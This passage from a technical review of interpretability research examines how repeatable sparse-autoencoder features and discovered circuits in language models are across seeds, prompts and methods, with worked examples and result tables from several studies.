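5. They train the new SAE on about 2 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for each original SAE.

A modest number of source SAEs provided enough stable latents to fill most of the dictionary. After the brief training, the dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues selected the least repeatable latents instead, the result was worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

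The pooled dictionary also scored higher than a standard SAE on some other tests. Its average interpretability score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the standard SAE, and classifiers that used a single latent were more accurate (0.673 compared with 0.656). But it scored lower on two tests of whether removing selected latents has the intended effect on a classifier (0.258 compared with 0.269, and 0.090 compared with 0.107).

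Gerasimov and colleagues limit their claim to this construction. They show that repeatability need not reduce reconstruction quality when researchers can combine several runs, but they don't show that a single run could achieve both. The selection also discards rare features by design, including any interpretable ones, like the latent for Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia. A direct test of repeatability would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and compare them. They might agree less than the selection suggests, since some latents moved to less repeatable directions during the final training.

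### Whether repeatable features are more accurate

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritize consistency across runs when training SAEs, because consistency lets them build on one another's findings. They also argue that high consistency is achievable, since TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations reached 0.80 on their consistency score with suitable design choices. In their experiments with artificial data, the score reliably tracked how well the SAEs recovered the true features.

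A method can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Always using the same seed makes an SAE perfectly repeatable without improving its features. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, needs no seed, and its directions are unique apart from their sign as long as no two have the same variance. Suppose a model has two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, and they occur independently, equally often and with the same range of strengths. PCA will always return one direction midway between them, 30 degrees from each, and a second perpendicular to the first, neither of which matches a feature.

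Runs that recover a true feature accurately must also agree with each other. If two runs each find a direction whose cosine with the true feature is at least $c > 0$, the cosine between the two directions is at least $2c^2 - 1$, or 0.805 for $c = 0.95$. A cosine below 0.805 therefore means that at least one run falls short of 0.95. Agreement does not establish accuracy, because both runs may be wrong.

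*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features, and testing their effects by intervening on the model. On this advice, consistency is a useful check but not proof of accuracy.

In tests with planted features, where researchers know the right answer, latents that are consistent across SAEs are often accurate, but not always. Marks and colleagues trained two ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions. The more closely a latent matched one in the other SAE, the more closely it tended to match a planted feature (correlation 0.625). But about 15 latents in each SAE closely matched latents in the other while resembling no planted feature. These latents were rarely active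 and disappeared when Marks and colleagues used their full method.

Wang, Quach and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 known features in 80 dimensions and trained each type of SAE with ten seeds. The table shows average cosine similarities after matching features one-to-one.

| SAE type | Cosine between runs | Cosine with planted features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
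| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAE was the most consistent and by far the most accurate. Among the others, the TopK SAE was the most consistent but no more accurate than the rest. The TopK runs also resembled each other more than they resembled the planted features, which suggests they shared some errors. In a second test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the strongest alternatives and had a higher reconstruction error. The large gain in accuracy may therefore depend on the details of the first test.

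Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with images. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and passed them through vision models. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single latent indicated whether the object was in the collage. If all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" is right 56 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the size of the set. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 95 percent for the Archetypal SAE, 94 percent for its relaxed version, 81 percent for TopK and 80 percent for PCA.

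An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, also builds its directions from averages of the data. In the earlier DINOv2 comparison, its average cosine between runs was 0.93, the same as for the relaxed Archetypal SAE, but it explained only 55 percent of the variance. In the collage test, it had the lowest accuracy of any method on each of the four vision models, including 76 percent on DINOv2. Two methods can therefore be equally repeatable but differ greatly in accuracy. Even the good result for Archetypal SAEs relied on dictionaries with exactly one latent per object, and nobody knows the right number of latents for a language model.

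## How circuits in one model change with data and method

The circuits that researchers find in a single trained model vary with the prompts they use and how they measure the importance of each connection. Most automated methods score every connection on every prompt, average the scores and keep the connections with the largest averages. Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) measured this variation in the most detail. Like most of the other evidence, their results come from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

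### Approximating the patching score

An edge's exact score on one prompt is the change in the output score $Y$ when the edge's corrupted value replaces its clean one. Computing it takes two forward passes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so exact scores for all of them on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million passes.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the exact score with a linear estimate,

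$$S_{\text{EAP}}(e) = \big(a_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - a_e(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_{a_e} Y(x) ,$$

where $a_e$ is the activation that the edge carries. The first factor is the distance that patching would move the activation. The second, the gradient, is the rate at which the output score changes as the activation moves. Two forward passes and one backward pass give both factors for every edge at once, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) explain in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

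The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the activation, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. If the response has levelled off near the clean input, the gradient there is close to zero even when replacing the whole activation would change the output a lot. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore measures the gradient at $K$ evenly spaced points between the clean and the corrupted input and uses the average:

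$$S_{\text{EAP-IG}}(e) = \big(a_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - a_e(x)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_{a_e} Y(x^k) .$$

One variant of this method moves the activations gradually instead of the inputs. Another, which takes less compute, averages only the gradients at the two ends.

### From variable scores to variable circuits

Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1799 to the year" with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean for exact scores, and often exceeded the mean for EAP scores. The variation in exact scores shows that an edge's importance differs between prompts, and EAP adds approximation error.

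Averaging removes much of this variation. If the prompts are independent, the relative uncertainty of an average over $n$ prompts is the relative spread divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation equal to the mean leaves an uncertainty of about 10 percent. That is accurate enough to tell that an edge belongs in the circuit if its average is several times the cut-off, so instability in the final circuit should come mainly from edges with averages close to the cut-off.

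To compare circuits, Méloux and colleagues use the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits with 20 edges each that share 14 score

$$\frac{14}{20 + 20 - 14} = \frac{14}{26} \approx 0.54 ,$$

although each contains 70 percent of the other. The index jumps more when circuits are small. Exchanging one edge in a circuit of 20 lowers it from 1 to 19/21, or 0.90, but two circuits with six edges that share five score only 5/7, or 0.71. Chance overlap is negligible for circuits of this size, because two random sets of 20 edges in GPT-2 small would rarely have even one edge in common.

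The table shows the average index between circuits that Méloux and colleagues found with EAP-IG. They changed the prompts by resampling the originals with replacement (the bootstrap), by generating new datasets or by paraphrasing. In subject-verb agreement (SVA), the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. They did not paraphrase the SVA prompts, which are very simple.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
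|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| SVA | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

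The index averaged 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 across new datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. Two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their edges at an index of 0.56, and about 88 percent at 0.79. The paraphrase average leaves out SVA, but this does not explain why the bootstrap average is lowest, because the three averages without SVA are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that sampling noise changes circuits more than a different kind of prompt does. The comparison may not support this, because a bootstrap sample should imitate a fresh draw of the same size. Circuits from new datasets should vary about as much as circuits from bootstrap samples, or more if the new prompts are also of a different kind. The large gap suggests that the experiments differed in another way, such as the number of prompts. The circuits' error rates also differed. On IOI, circuits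 from Llama 3.2 1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66 percent of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but 15 percent with new datasets. Until someone explains this difference, neither 0.56 nor 0.79 is a safe estimate of how much a circuit would change with another researcher's prompts.

They also report that circuits in the Llama models are less stable than those in GPT-2 small. However, IOI is the only task in the table that allows a fair comparison, and the Llama circuits for it had about 7 edges, compared with 20 for GPT-2 small. Part of the difference in stability may come from how the index treats small circuits.

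Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size must share about 89 percent of their edges to reach 0.8, so two circuits with six edges would have to be identical. Of the eight settings in the table, only SVA in GPT-2 small passes. That circuit has a single edge, so its perfect score shows only that the same edge came first every time. A fixed threshold is easier to interpret if researchers also report the circuit's size.

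### Changing the method instead of the data

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the method. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, they found a circuit with each of seven combinations of settings and compared each one with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. The settings were the type of EAP, the way of combining scores, and the replacement value for edges outside the circuit.

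On Greater-Than, the circuit least like the median circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with it. This circuit was found by taking the median of the scores instead of their sum, and by patching with corrupted values instead of averages. It had 10 edges, the median circuit had 28, and they shared 3. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of 9 and 6 edges that shared one. Each of these low-overlap circuits differs from the median circuit in two settings, so the figures do not show which setting matters more. The effect was smaller on SVA, where the overlap never fell below 0.53.

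Some of these circuits described the model poorly. On IOI, the five circuits that Méloux and colleagues found by patching with corrupted values ranged from 3 to 12 edges, and each gave a different answer from the full model on 69 percent of prompts. Because circuits of such different sizes failed equally often, their edges may have little influence on the output. If so, the low overlap is evidence that the search is unreliable, but not that the model has several good circuits for the task.

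A low index can also reflect a difference in circuit size rather than disagreement. In the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, one variant of EAP returned 448 edges for IOI, while the median circuit had seven. Their index was 0.016, so the larger circuit must have contained all seven edges of the smaller one. To address this problem, *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) also divides the number of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit, which would give the two Llama circuits a score of 1.

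Circuits found under widely different settings still share many edges. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, varying the data and several settings at once. Of the 32,491 possible edges, only 464 ever appeared in a circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30 percent of the circuits. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92 percent. A single run would therefore probably find the most important edges, along with others that depend on the settings.

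The way the input is corrupted also affects the results. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the input by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. They varied the strength of the noise from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits was most variable, relative to its average, at about 0.2. Weak noise tests which edges carry small changes in the input, and the model need not use the same edges to carry the large changes that strong noise produces.

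The circuit found also depends on the value used to replace the activations of components outside it. Mondorf and colleagues looked for circuits in a small, 58-million-parameter model that they had trained to edit strings, for example by copying or reversing them. Replacing the excluded activations with zero led to notably different circuits than replacing them with their averages, even when the zero-based circuits were highly faithful. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carries, including any constant value that later layers rely on, while replacing it with its average removes only what varies between inputs. A component that always supplies the same constant can therefore be essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation.

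### A more accurate score

Wu and colleagues proposed a different scoring method in June 2026, which they call conductance-based EAP (CEAP). EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. This gives every step between the clean and the corrupted input the same weight, even if the activation moves a long way in one step and hardly at all in the next. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

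$$S_{\text{CEAP}}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_{a_e} Y(x^k)\cdot \big(a_e(x^{k+1}) - a_e(x^k)\big) .$$

Here $x^0$ is the clean input and $x^K$ the corrupted one. Wu and colleagues go in the opposite direction, which reverses the sign of the scores but does not change which edges they select by absolute score.

An invented example shows the effect, with $K = 2$ and two edges that contribute separately to the output. The activation on edge A moves by 0.9 in the first step and 0.1 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 5. The activation on edge B moves by 0.5 in each step, with a gradient of 2 both times. CEAP gives A a score of $1 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.4$ and B a score of 2, which are the exact effects of patching them. EAP-IG multiplies each edge's average gradient by its total activation change, which is 1 for both edges. It therefore gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, ranking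 the less important edge first.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate contributions, conductance always ranks edges correctly, but the EAP-IG score can rank them incorrectly. Real transformers also combine signals in other ways, so the theorem covers only part of their computation.

Researchers tested whether CEAP also makes circuits more repeatable by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and comparing the resulting circuits in pairs. They tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 160M and Pythia 2.8B at a range of circuit sizes, and treated each prompt template separately because different templates led to different circuits. The Jaccard index was higher for CEAP than for EAP-IG or about the same, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

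The gain is thus not uniform. Even exact scores vary between prompts by about half their mean, and a better approximation such as CEAP cannot remove that variation. The theorem concerns whether the ranking is correct, not how much it changes between samples. Wu and colleagues believe the more accurate ranking explains the improvement in stability, but the resampling test alone does not establish this.

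They also found that faithfulness can vary widely between prompts. They define it as the change in the circuit's output score between the corrupted and clean inputs divided by the full model's change, so 1 is ideal. On one SVA prompt, faithfulness differed from 1 by 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and by about 80 for a larger one. Values this extreme occurred mostly when the model's change was close to zero. For example, if the model's score changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21 even though the two changes differ by only 0.2. A very bad score on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit lacks something important.

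### Circuits with guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the edges that stay in the circuit when the data changes, instead of making the scores more accurate. It works with any existing search method, such as EAP-IG.

1. They delete each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability $p$, and repeat this 1,000 times to get 1,000 smaller datasets.
2. They run the search on each of these datasets and count how often each edge appears in the circuit.
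3. They include an edge if its inclusion rate is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.9, and exclude it if its exclusion rate is. If neither holds, the procedure abstains and leaves the edge out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Changing one prompt can affect a run only if that run keeps the prompt. If someone changes $r$ prompts, a run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, so an edge's inclusion rate can change by at most $1 - p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half as long as $p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$. The largest number of changes that the guarantee covers is

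$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.9$, this is 50. Anani and colleagues state that a certified edge is guaranteed to stay certified, but their proof shows only that the majority of runs would still include it. Its inclusion rate could therefore fall below $\tau$, and the procedure could abstain.

The large values of $r$ are likely to exclude edges that are important for only some prompts, even if their average effect is large. For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts per task and deleted 95 or 99 percent of them, which leaves an average of five prompts or one. At 99 percent, about 37 percent of the resulting datasets would contain no prompts unless the procedure redraws them. An edge that passes must therefore matter for almost any prompt on its own.

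Certified circuits for IOI reached perfect accuracy on held-out prompts with 12.9 percent of the model's edges, compared with 30 percent for ordinary EAP-IG. For Greater-Than, the figures were 1 percent for certified circuits and 4 percent for EAP-IG. Certification makes a circuit more stable, but the certified IOI circuits are still too large to understand. In GPT-2 small, 12.9 percent of the edges is about 4,200, over 200 times as many as in the IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues studied.

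Anani and colleagues also tested seed dependence directly, though only in vision models. For each of 100 image classes, they reran the certification 40 times with different random deletions, and the average Jaccard index between the circuits was 0.973. High agreement was to be expected, because the model, images and search method stayed the same and each run averaged over 1,000 smaller datasets. The result shows that 1,000 repetitions are enough to make the random deletions almost irrelevant, but it does not test whether another search method would find the same circuit.

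On a vision model, Anani and colleagues saved the scores for each image and reused them for every smaller dataset, so repeating the search 1,000 times took only 2.4 times as long as a single search. The same shortcut should work for a bootstrap of EAP-IG circuits, because the score for each prompt does not depend on the other prompts.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proves that a given circuit's output stays close to the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to an image, or for a whole range of replacement values. The experiments use vision models. The proof does not show whether a new search would find the same circuit again. A toy example in the paper illustrates the difference. The model has two binary inputs and always outputs the second. One component copies the second input, so it is a complete circuit on its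 own. Two other components, one computing the first input and the other computing whether the inputs differ, give the same output only when combined. Both circuits match the model perfectly and contain no unnecessary parts.

### Learning a circuit as a mask

Scoring methods rate each edge separately, but it is also possible to optimise the whole circuit at once. Mondorf and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a number $s_i$ for each activation. A smooth switch $m_i = \sigma(\beta s_i)$, which lies between 0 and 1, mixes the original activation $z_i$ with a replacement value $\tilde z_i$:

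$$z_i' = m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\,\tilde z_i .$$

Training minimises the difference between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, plus a penalty for keeping activations, $\lambda \sum_i m_i$. Raising $\beta$ during training pushes each switch towards 0 or 1. In a check on four small transformers with circuits built in by design, the method recovered every neuron correctly.

Some other methods draw the mask at random, but here a given set of $s_i$ always produces the same mask, which removes one source of seed dependence. A repeated result would still apply only to the same model, training examples, replacement values and penalty. If two components can perform the same function, the objective does not determine which one the circuit should contain.

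High overlap is also weaker evidence that two runs found the same circuit when the circuits are large. In the string-editing model, the largest circuit kept 39 percent of the activations, and circuits for different operations mostly had a Jaccard index of 0.20 to 0.30. Two random selections of 30 percent of the activations would have an index of about 0.18. For circuits this large, overlap between runs should be well above both the chance level and the overlap between different operations before it counts as evidence of the same circuit.

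### Circuits made of features

When the nodes of a circuit are latents instead of attention heads and MLP blocks, the seed used to train the dictionary affects the circuit too. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) builds circuits of this kind to steer language models, using public SAEs for several layers of Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It connects two latents in neighbouring SAEs if both are active on a prompt and the cosine between their decoder directions is above a threshold. It then keeps the edges that are more frequent on prompts showing a behaviour, such as toxicity, than on contrasting prompts. At each layer, it averages the decoder directions of the remaining latents and adds a constant multiple of this average to the model's activations.

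Such a circuit can be less stable across dictionary seeds than the dictionaries it comes from, because an edge can reappear only if the latents at both ends do. Earlier estimates of the average chance that a latent reappears range from 42 percent in Pythia to 75 percent in GPT-2. If the two latents reappeared independently, the chance of both reappearing would be 18 to 56 percent. The true chance may be higher, because latents that fire often are more repeatable and also more likely to enter a circuit.

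Saadatinia and colleagues draw an edge between latents in different layers when their decoder directions are similar and both are active on the same prompt. For Gemma, they use the Gemma Scope SAEs, which share a starting seed, so some of the similarity between decoder directions may come from that seed. Requiring both latents to be active makes a false connection less likely but does not rule it out. They acknowledge that the two criteria only approximate causal influence, and they rely on steering experiments for evidence that the circuits affect the model.

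In those experiments, CircuitSteer was the only one of nine methods that reduced the unwanted behaviour while keeping the text fluent in all eight combinations of model and dataset. This success does not require a unique circuit, because averaging can hide large differences between circuits. Suppose two circuits each have 20 latents at a layer and none in common, and every pair of latents has a decoder cosine of 0.3. The cosine between the two averages is then

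$$\frac{20 \times 0.3}{1 + 19 \times 0.3} \approx 0.90 .$$

Two circuits with no edges in common would have a Jaccard index of 0 but could still push the model in nearly the same direction. Edge overlap and steering vector similarity therefore measure different things, and highly similar steering vectors do not show that a researcher would see the same features in both circuits.

Attribution graphs depend on the dictionary in a similar way, although each describes a single prompt rather than an average over a dataset. One transcoder might represent a blue square with two latents, while another, trained with a different seed, uses only one. The first graph could then show two nodes that each contribute to the answer, and the second one node with a larger contribution, even though the model did the same computation. To measure how much a graph depends on the dictionary's seed, a researcher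 would have to train new transcoders for every layer, rebuild the graph for the same prompt, and compare the influence of groups of related latents as well as individual edges.

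## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs that both solve the IOI task with perfect accuracy but barely overlap, with a Jaccard index of only 0.04. One explanation is that the search is noisy, so each run keeps different edges that hardly matter. Another is that the model has redundant routes, separate sets of connections that can each perform the task. A third is that the model computes the task differently on different inputs, and each circuit reflects the prompts used to find it.

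Transfer tests help tell these explanations apart. The researcher takes a circuit found on one set of inputs and measures how well it works on another.

| Explanation | A new search on the same inputs | The circuit on the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The search is noisy | Returns a different circuit | Works about as well |
| The model has redundant routes | May return either route | Works about as well |
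| The model computes the task differently | Returns a similar circuit | Works clearly worse |

Good transfer is consistent with both noise and redundancy. Researchers can distinguish the two by removing the circuits from the full model. If two separate routes can each produce the behaviour, removing one should leave most of it intact, while removing both should destroy it. Perfect accuracy alone, as in the IOI example, does not show that the full model relies on either subgraph.

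### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) to test whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation satisfies the field's criteria.

One of their networks has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), so the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. For each possible circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and ran what remained. They found 85 circuits that made no errors.

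They then asked what the neurons in each circuit compute. Working forward from the inputs, they listed every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

One can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be written in two ways:

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot (A \land B) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (A \land \lnot B) \lor (\lnot A \land B).$$

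Both formulas give the same output but use different intermediate values. To test whether a group of neurons represents $A \land B$, a researcher replaces the group's activations with those from another input. Suppose the current input is $A=1$, $B=0$, and the replacement comes from $A=B=1$. The first formula then becomes $1 \land \lnot 1 = 0$, so the network's output should change from 1 to 0. An algorithm passes if every such replacement has the predicted effect. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR on this network. Both passed, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

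These counts don't mean that the network has thousands of mechanisms. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only trivially, since adding a harmless edge to a working circuit produces another working circuit. However, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also considered only interpretations that assign each gate to one neuron, so the true number may be higher.

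As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, possibly because the network had less spare capacity.

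A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The full network has at least that many, because its earlier layers together form a valid circuit for their part of the computation.

Nobody can repeat this enumeration on a language model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which gives $2^{32{,}491}$ possible sets of edges. Researchers therefore have to compare the circuits their searches find.

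### Different circuits with the same function

Makou and colleagues made this comparison in June 2026, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and must then produce the target. In each of four conditions, the words came from a different frequency band, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands. The copying rule was the same in all five conditions.

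They searched for circuits with ACDC, which goes through the edges and removes each one whose patching changes the output by less than a threshold. Each removal affects later measurements, so a small early difference can lead to a different circuit. They ran three searches for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed considerably, but word frequency explained little of the difference. In Pythia 1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was between 0.013 and 0.032 in all five models and was statistically reliable, but most of the variation also appeared when the search was repeated on new prompts from the same band.

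To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If these extra edges were specific to one word-frequency band, they should have raised accuracy mainly on that band. In Pythia 1.4B, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, compared with 0.010 for the same number of random edges. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the edges' own band.

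The edges common to all five conditions were not enough by themselves. In Pythia 1.4B, they recovered only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. But a larger core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. This would be expected if some edges can substitute for others, because an edge drops out of the intersection if even one search returns an alternative.

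In another experiment, which did not depend on the circuits, Makou and colleagues copied the residual-stream activation at the final position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time. This rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands.

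Removing any one of the 75 circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to below 0.5 percent. This is evidence against a second, separate route that could do the task alone, although the corrupted values used in the removal might interfere with such a route. The redundancy may instead consist of small alternative paths around a shared core. Makou and colleagues consider it well supported that the searches are noisy and the circuits interchangeable, but leave open whether the model has several independent routes.

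However, the circuits worked better in one direction than the other. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1 percent on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7 percent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement supports this explanation, since the circuits for rarer nouns were not systematically larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Edges found in only one band again helped almost as much on the others.

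A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a difference, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired only copying, while disabling MLP blocks impaired only the use of the table, so the two rules relied on different components.

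The same search and transfer tests detected this difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, and circuits for different rules averaged 0.21. Accuracy was 99.9 percent on a circuit's own rule and 57.7 percent on the other. The tests can therefore distinguish mechanisms, at least when those mechanisms use largely different components. A subtler difference in a language model might be harder to find.

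The main result also covers only one family of models, two tasks and one kind of change in the input. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so it cannot show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions. It also does not distinguish features within a component. The copying test could reliably detect only own-band advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

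### How the level of evaluation hides disagreement

Makou and colleagues used an edge-level test, in which only the selected edges carry values from the clean input and all others carry corrupted values. Many studies use a more lenient source-level test, in which all of a component's outgoing edges carry clean values if at least one of them was selected, including those the search rejected.

Suppose an attention head A sends its output to components B, C and D. One circuit contains only the edge from A to B, and another only the edge from A to C. Their Jaccard index is 0, and an edge-level test evaluates them separately. A source-level test restores all three of A's outgoing edges in both cases, so it runs the same computation for both circuits and gives them the same score.

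In Pythia 1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions had an accuracy of about 0.12 in the edge-level test but about 0.97 in the source-level test. The gap was smaller in Pythia 70M, at 0.22. Tests that keep or replace whole attention heads, like those Wang and colleagues ran for IOI, likewise cannot show which of a head's connections matter.

Success in a source-level transfer test is therefore weak evidence that two sets of edges are interchangeable. Failure is stronger evidence that they are not, because the circuit fails even with extra connections.

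### Prompt templates and paraphrases

Changing a prompt's wording can change a circuit more than changing word frequency does. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written with several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. The circuits also depended on the template for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia 160M.

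Noise alone cannot explain this pattern, because it would also make circuits within each group differ. Redundancy could explain it if a template slightly favours one of two equivalent routes, so that the search returns the same one each time. Measuring overlap between circuits cannot rule this out, and most of the evidence from Wu and colleagues is about overlap. In one case, though, a circuit from one prompt clearly failed to transfer to another. When they used it to encourage plural verbs on the second prompt, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

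They also examined models trained to have few non-zero weights, in case this forced different templates to share a circuit. Overlap between templates increased, but for one task, overlap with other tasks increased by a similar amount. The templates may therefore have shared more components without sharing a single algorithm.

Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, while the earlier resampling study led by Méloux compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. This difference could explain why the results seem to conflict with the earlier study's average Jaccard index of 0.80 between circuits from original and paraphrased prompts. If half of the prompts depend on one set of edges and half on a separate set, single-prompt circuits from the two halves will not overlap. A circuit averaged over the dataset can include both sets, and paraphrasing will hardly change it if the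 proportion of each kind of prompt stays the same.

The choice of task also matters. The near-zero overlap comes from subject-verb agreement, which the paraphrase experiment left out. Wu and colleagues, citing the 2025 preprint of the resampling study, say that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. The average of 0.80 comes from the version published at ICML in 2026, so a revision between the two versions may explain part of the contrast.

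Two prompts can also use the same components in different ways. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) traced the signals that attention heads receive during IOI. The circuits for individual prompts formed clusters, and the signals that heads received differed systematically between clusters. Across prompts in different languages, the model often reused the same components with language-specific signals. The amount of overlap between two circuits therefore doesn't prove whether they share a mechanism.

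### Circuits that fail on other versions of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this more directly in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They created 32 versions of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. In one task, entity binding, the model reads which object is in each of several boxes and then must name the object in a particular box. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version and tested each circuit on the other versions. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

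The table shows how many of the 136 pairs of circuits transferred in both directions, one direction or neither.

| Task | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because the circuit for a difficult version may contain everything an easier version needs, plus more. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. A difference in circuit size might explain such failures in Pythia, but not here, because Rai and colleagues gave each circuit the same share of the model's edges, 5 percent.

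Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the drop in faithfulness exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts, but this margin leaves out variation from the search. Repeating the search on each version and testing the new circuit would show how much of the failure comes from noise in the search.

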